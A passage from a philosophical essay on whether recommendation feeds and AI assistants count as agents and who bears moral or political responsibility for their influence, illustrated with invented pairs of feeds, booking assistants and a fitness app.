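Most directors think the feed will increase viewing and most think it is safe, but most oppose launching it. If the company votes on each question separately and then applies its rule, it will launch a feed that two of its three directors oppose. If it votes only on the launch, it will reject the feed even though it holds two views that commit it to launching. To act consistently, the company needs a procedure for settling such conflicts, and that procedure can give the company a position that most of its directors do not hold.

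List and Pettit think we can hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A large platform could meet these conditions. It can run trials to learn how a feed affects people, it has staff who can assess the results, and it can change the objective. It needn't have intended the effects to be responsible for them. If it trained its feed only for watch time but then learns from its own data that the feed is turning people into chess fans, keeping the feed as it is becomes a choice.

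Lukes's account leads to a similar conclusion, because he holds agents responsible for harms they could have prevented by acting differently. He thinks this helps to expose excuses. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the US Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that under the Constitution, state and local officials were supposed to respond first. But a sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request and sent help. When a company claims that its algorithm merely reflects what users do, we can likewise ask whether it could have chosen another objective, and whether a competitor has done so.

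In other cases, there may be no single responsible agent. Hayward and Lukes discuss a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to flatten his house with a tractor. The driver blames the bank, which takes orders from the East, and concludes, "Maybe there's nobody to shoot." A teenager's taste may similarly come partly from video makers seeking views, advertisers paying for them, and other viewers whose clicks trained the feed. Pettit himself accepts that agents don't intend everything they jointly bring about. In *A conversation on power and republicanism*, he and Haugaard agree that a significant number of inequalities are unintended effects of social action.

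Hayward and Lukes both answer this by separating moral responsibility, which involves blame, from *political responsibility*, which people can share without being at fault. People who are politically responsible for an outcome ought to help correct it. A platform may not deserve blame for every taste its users pick up from one another, but it is better placed than any video maker to change how the feed works.

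However, the company's role doesn't settle whether its feed is an agent. An employee can act for an employer and still be an agent. The booking assistant also belongs to a company, so if we attribute the feed's influence to its owner, we should attribute the assistant's planning to its owner too, and the comparison between the two systems doesn't change. The company's responsibility doesn't depend on that comparison, because a company can be fully responsible for a simple click predictor that has hardly any agency.

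The line between a company and its systems may also become less clear. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation", that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and its owners could be liable for harms they could reasonably have prevented. If such a corporation ran a feed, calling the company the real agent would be less informative, because the company's decisions would come from AI systems.

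### Pairs that differ in one respect

Real feeds and assistants differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference affects our judgment. Invented pairs that differ in only one respect make this easier to tell.

Suppose two men see the same videos in the same order and become equally fond of chess. The first man's feed picked each video because he was likely to click on it. The second man's feed was trying to make him a chess fan, because chess fans watch more. Only the second feed would choose different videos if chess fans began to watch less, so it has agency with respect to its viewer's tastes that the first lacks. Measuring only how much the men's tastes changed would miss this difference, because they changed equally.

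Suppose both feeds aim to make a viewer keen on chess, but one plans a week ahead and the other plans six months ahead. His taste for chess starts at 0.2. Funny clips would raise it to 0.3 within a week and no further. Lessons would bore him at first, lowering it to 0.15, but would raise it to 0.8 after six months. The feed that plans a week ahead shows him clips, and the other gives him lessons. The feed that gives lessons seems to be the more capable agent, because it accepts an early drop in his interest to reach a distant goal.

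The same is true of two assistants that both aim to keep a woman's travel costs down. Her usual ticket costs £30, or £20 with a railcard that costs £35. An assistant that considers only the next trip will skip the railcard, since buying it would bring the cost to £55. One that looks ahead to six trips will buy it and spend £155 instead of £180. Planning further ahead adds the same sort of ability in both pairs, even though one pair deals with a man's tastes and the other with train fares.

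Finally, consider two women who use the same fitness app, designed to get people to enjoy running. It shows them the same films, adjusts to their moods in the same way, and succeeds with both. Only one of them was asked beforehand, and she agreed to let it try. The app exercised the same agency in each case, just as a surgeon needs the same skill to remove an appendix whether or not the patient consented. But the woman who wasn't asked has a complaint that the other doesn't, even if she is happy to be a runner.

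Consent would affect the app itself if the woman could withdraw it. The app would then have to stop when she told it to, even if it had almost succeeded. The right to withdraw would protect her most in the first few weeks, while she still dislikes running enough to want to stop.
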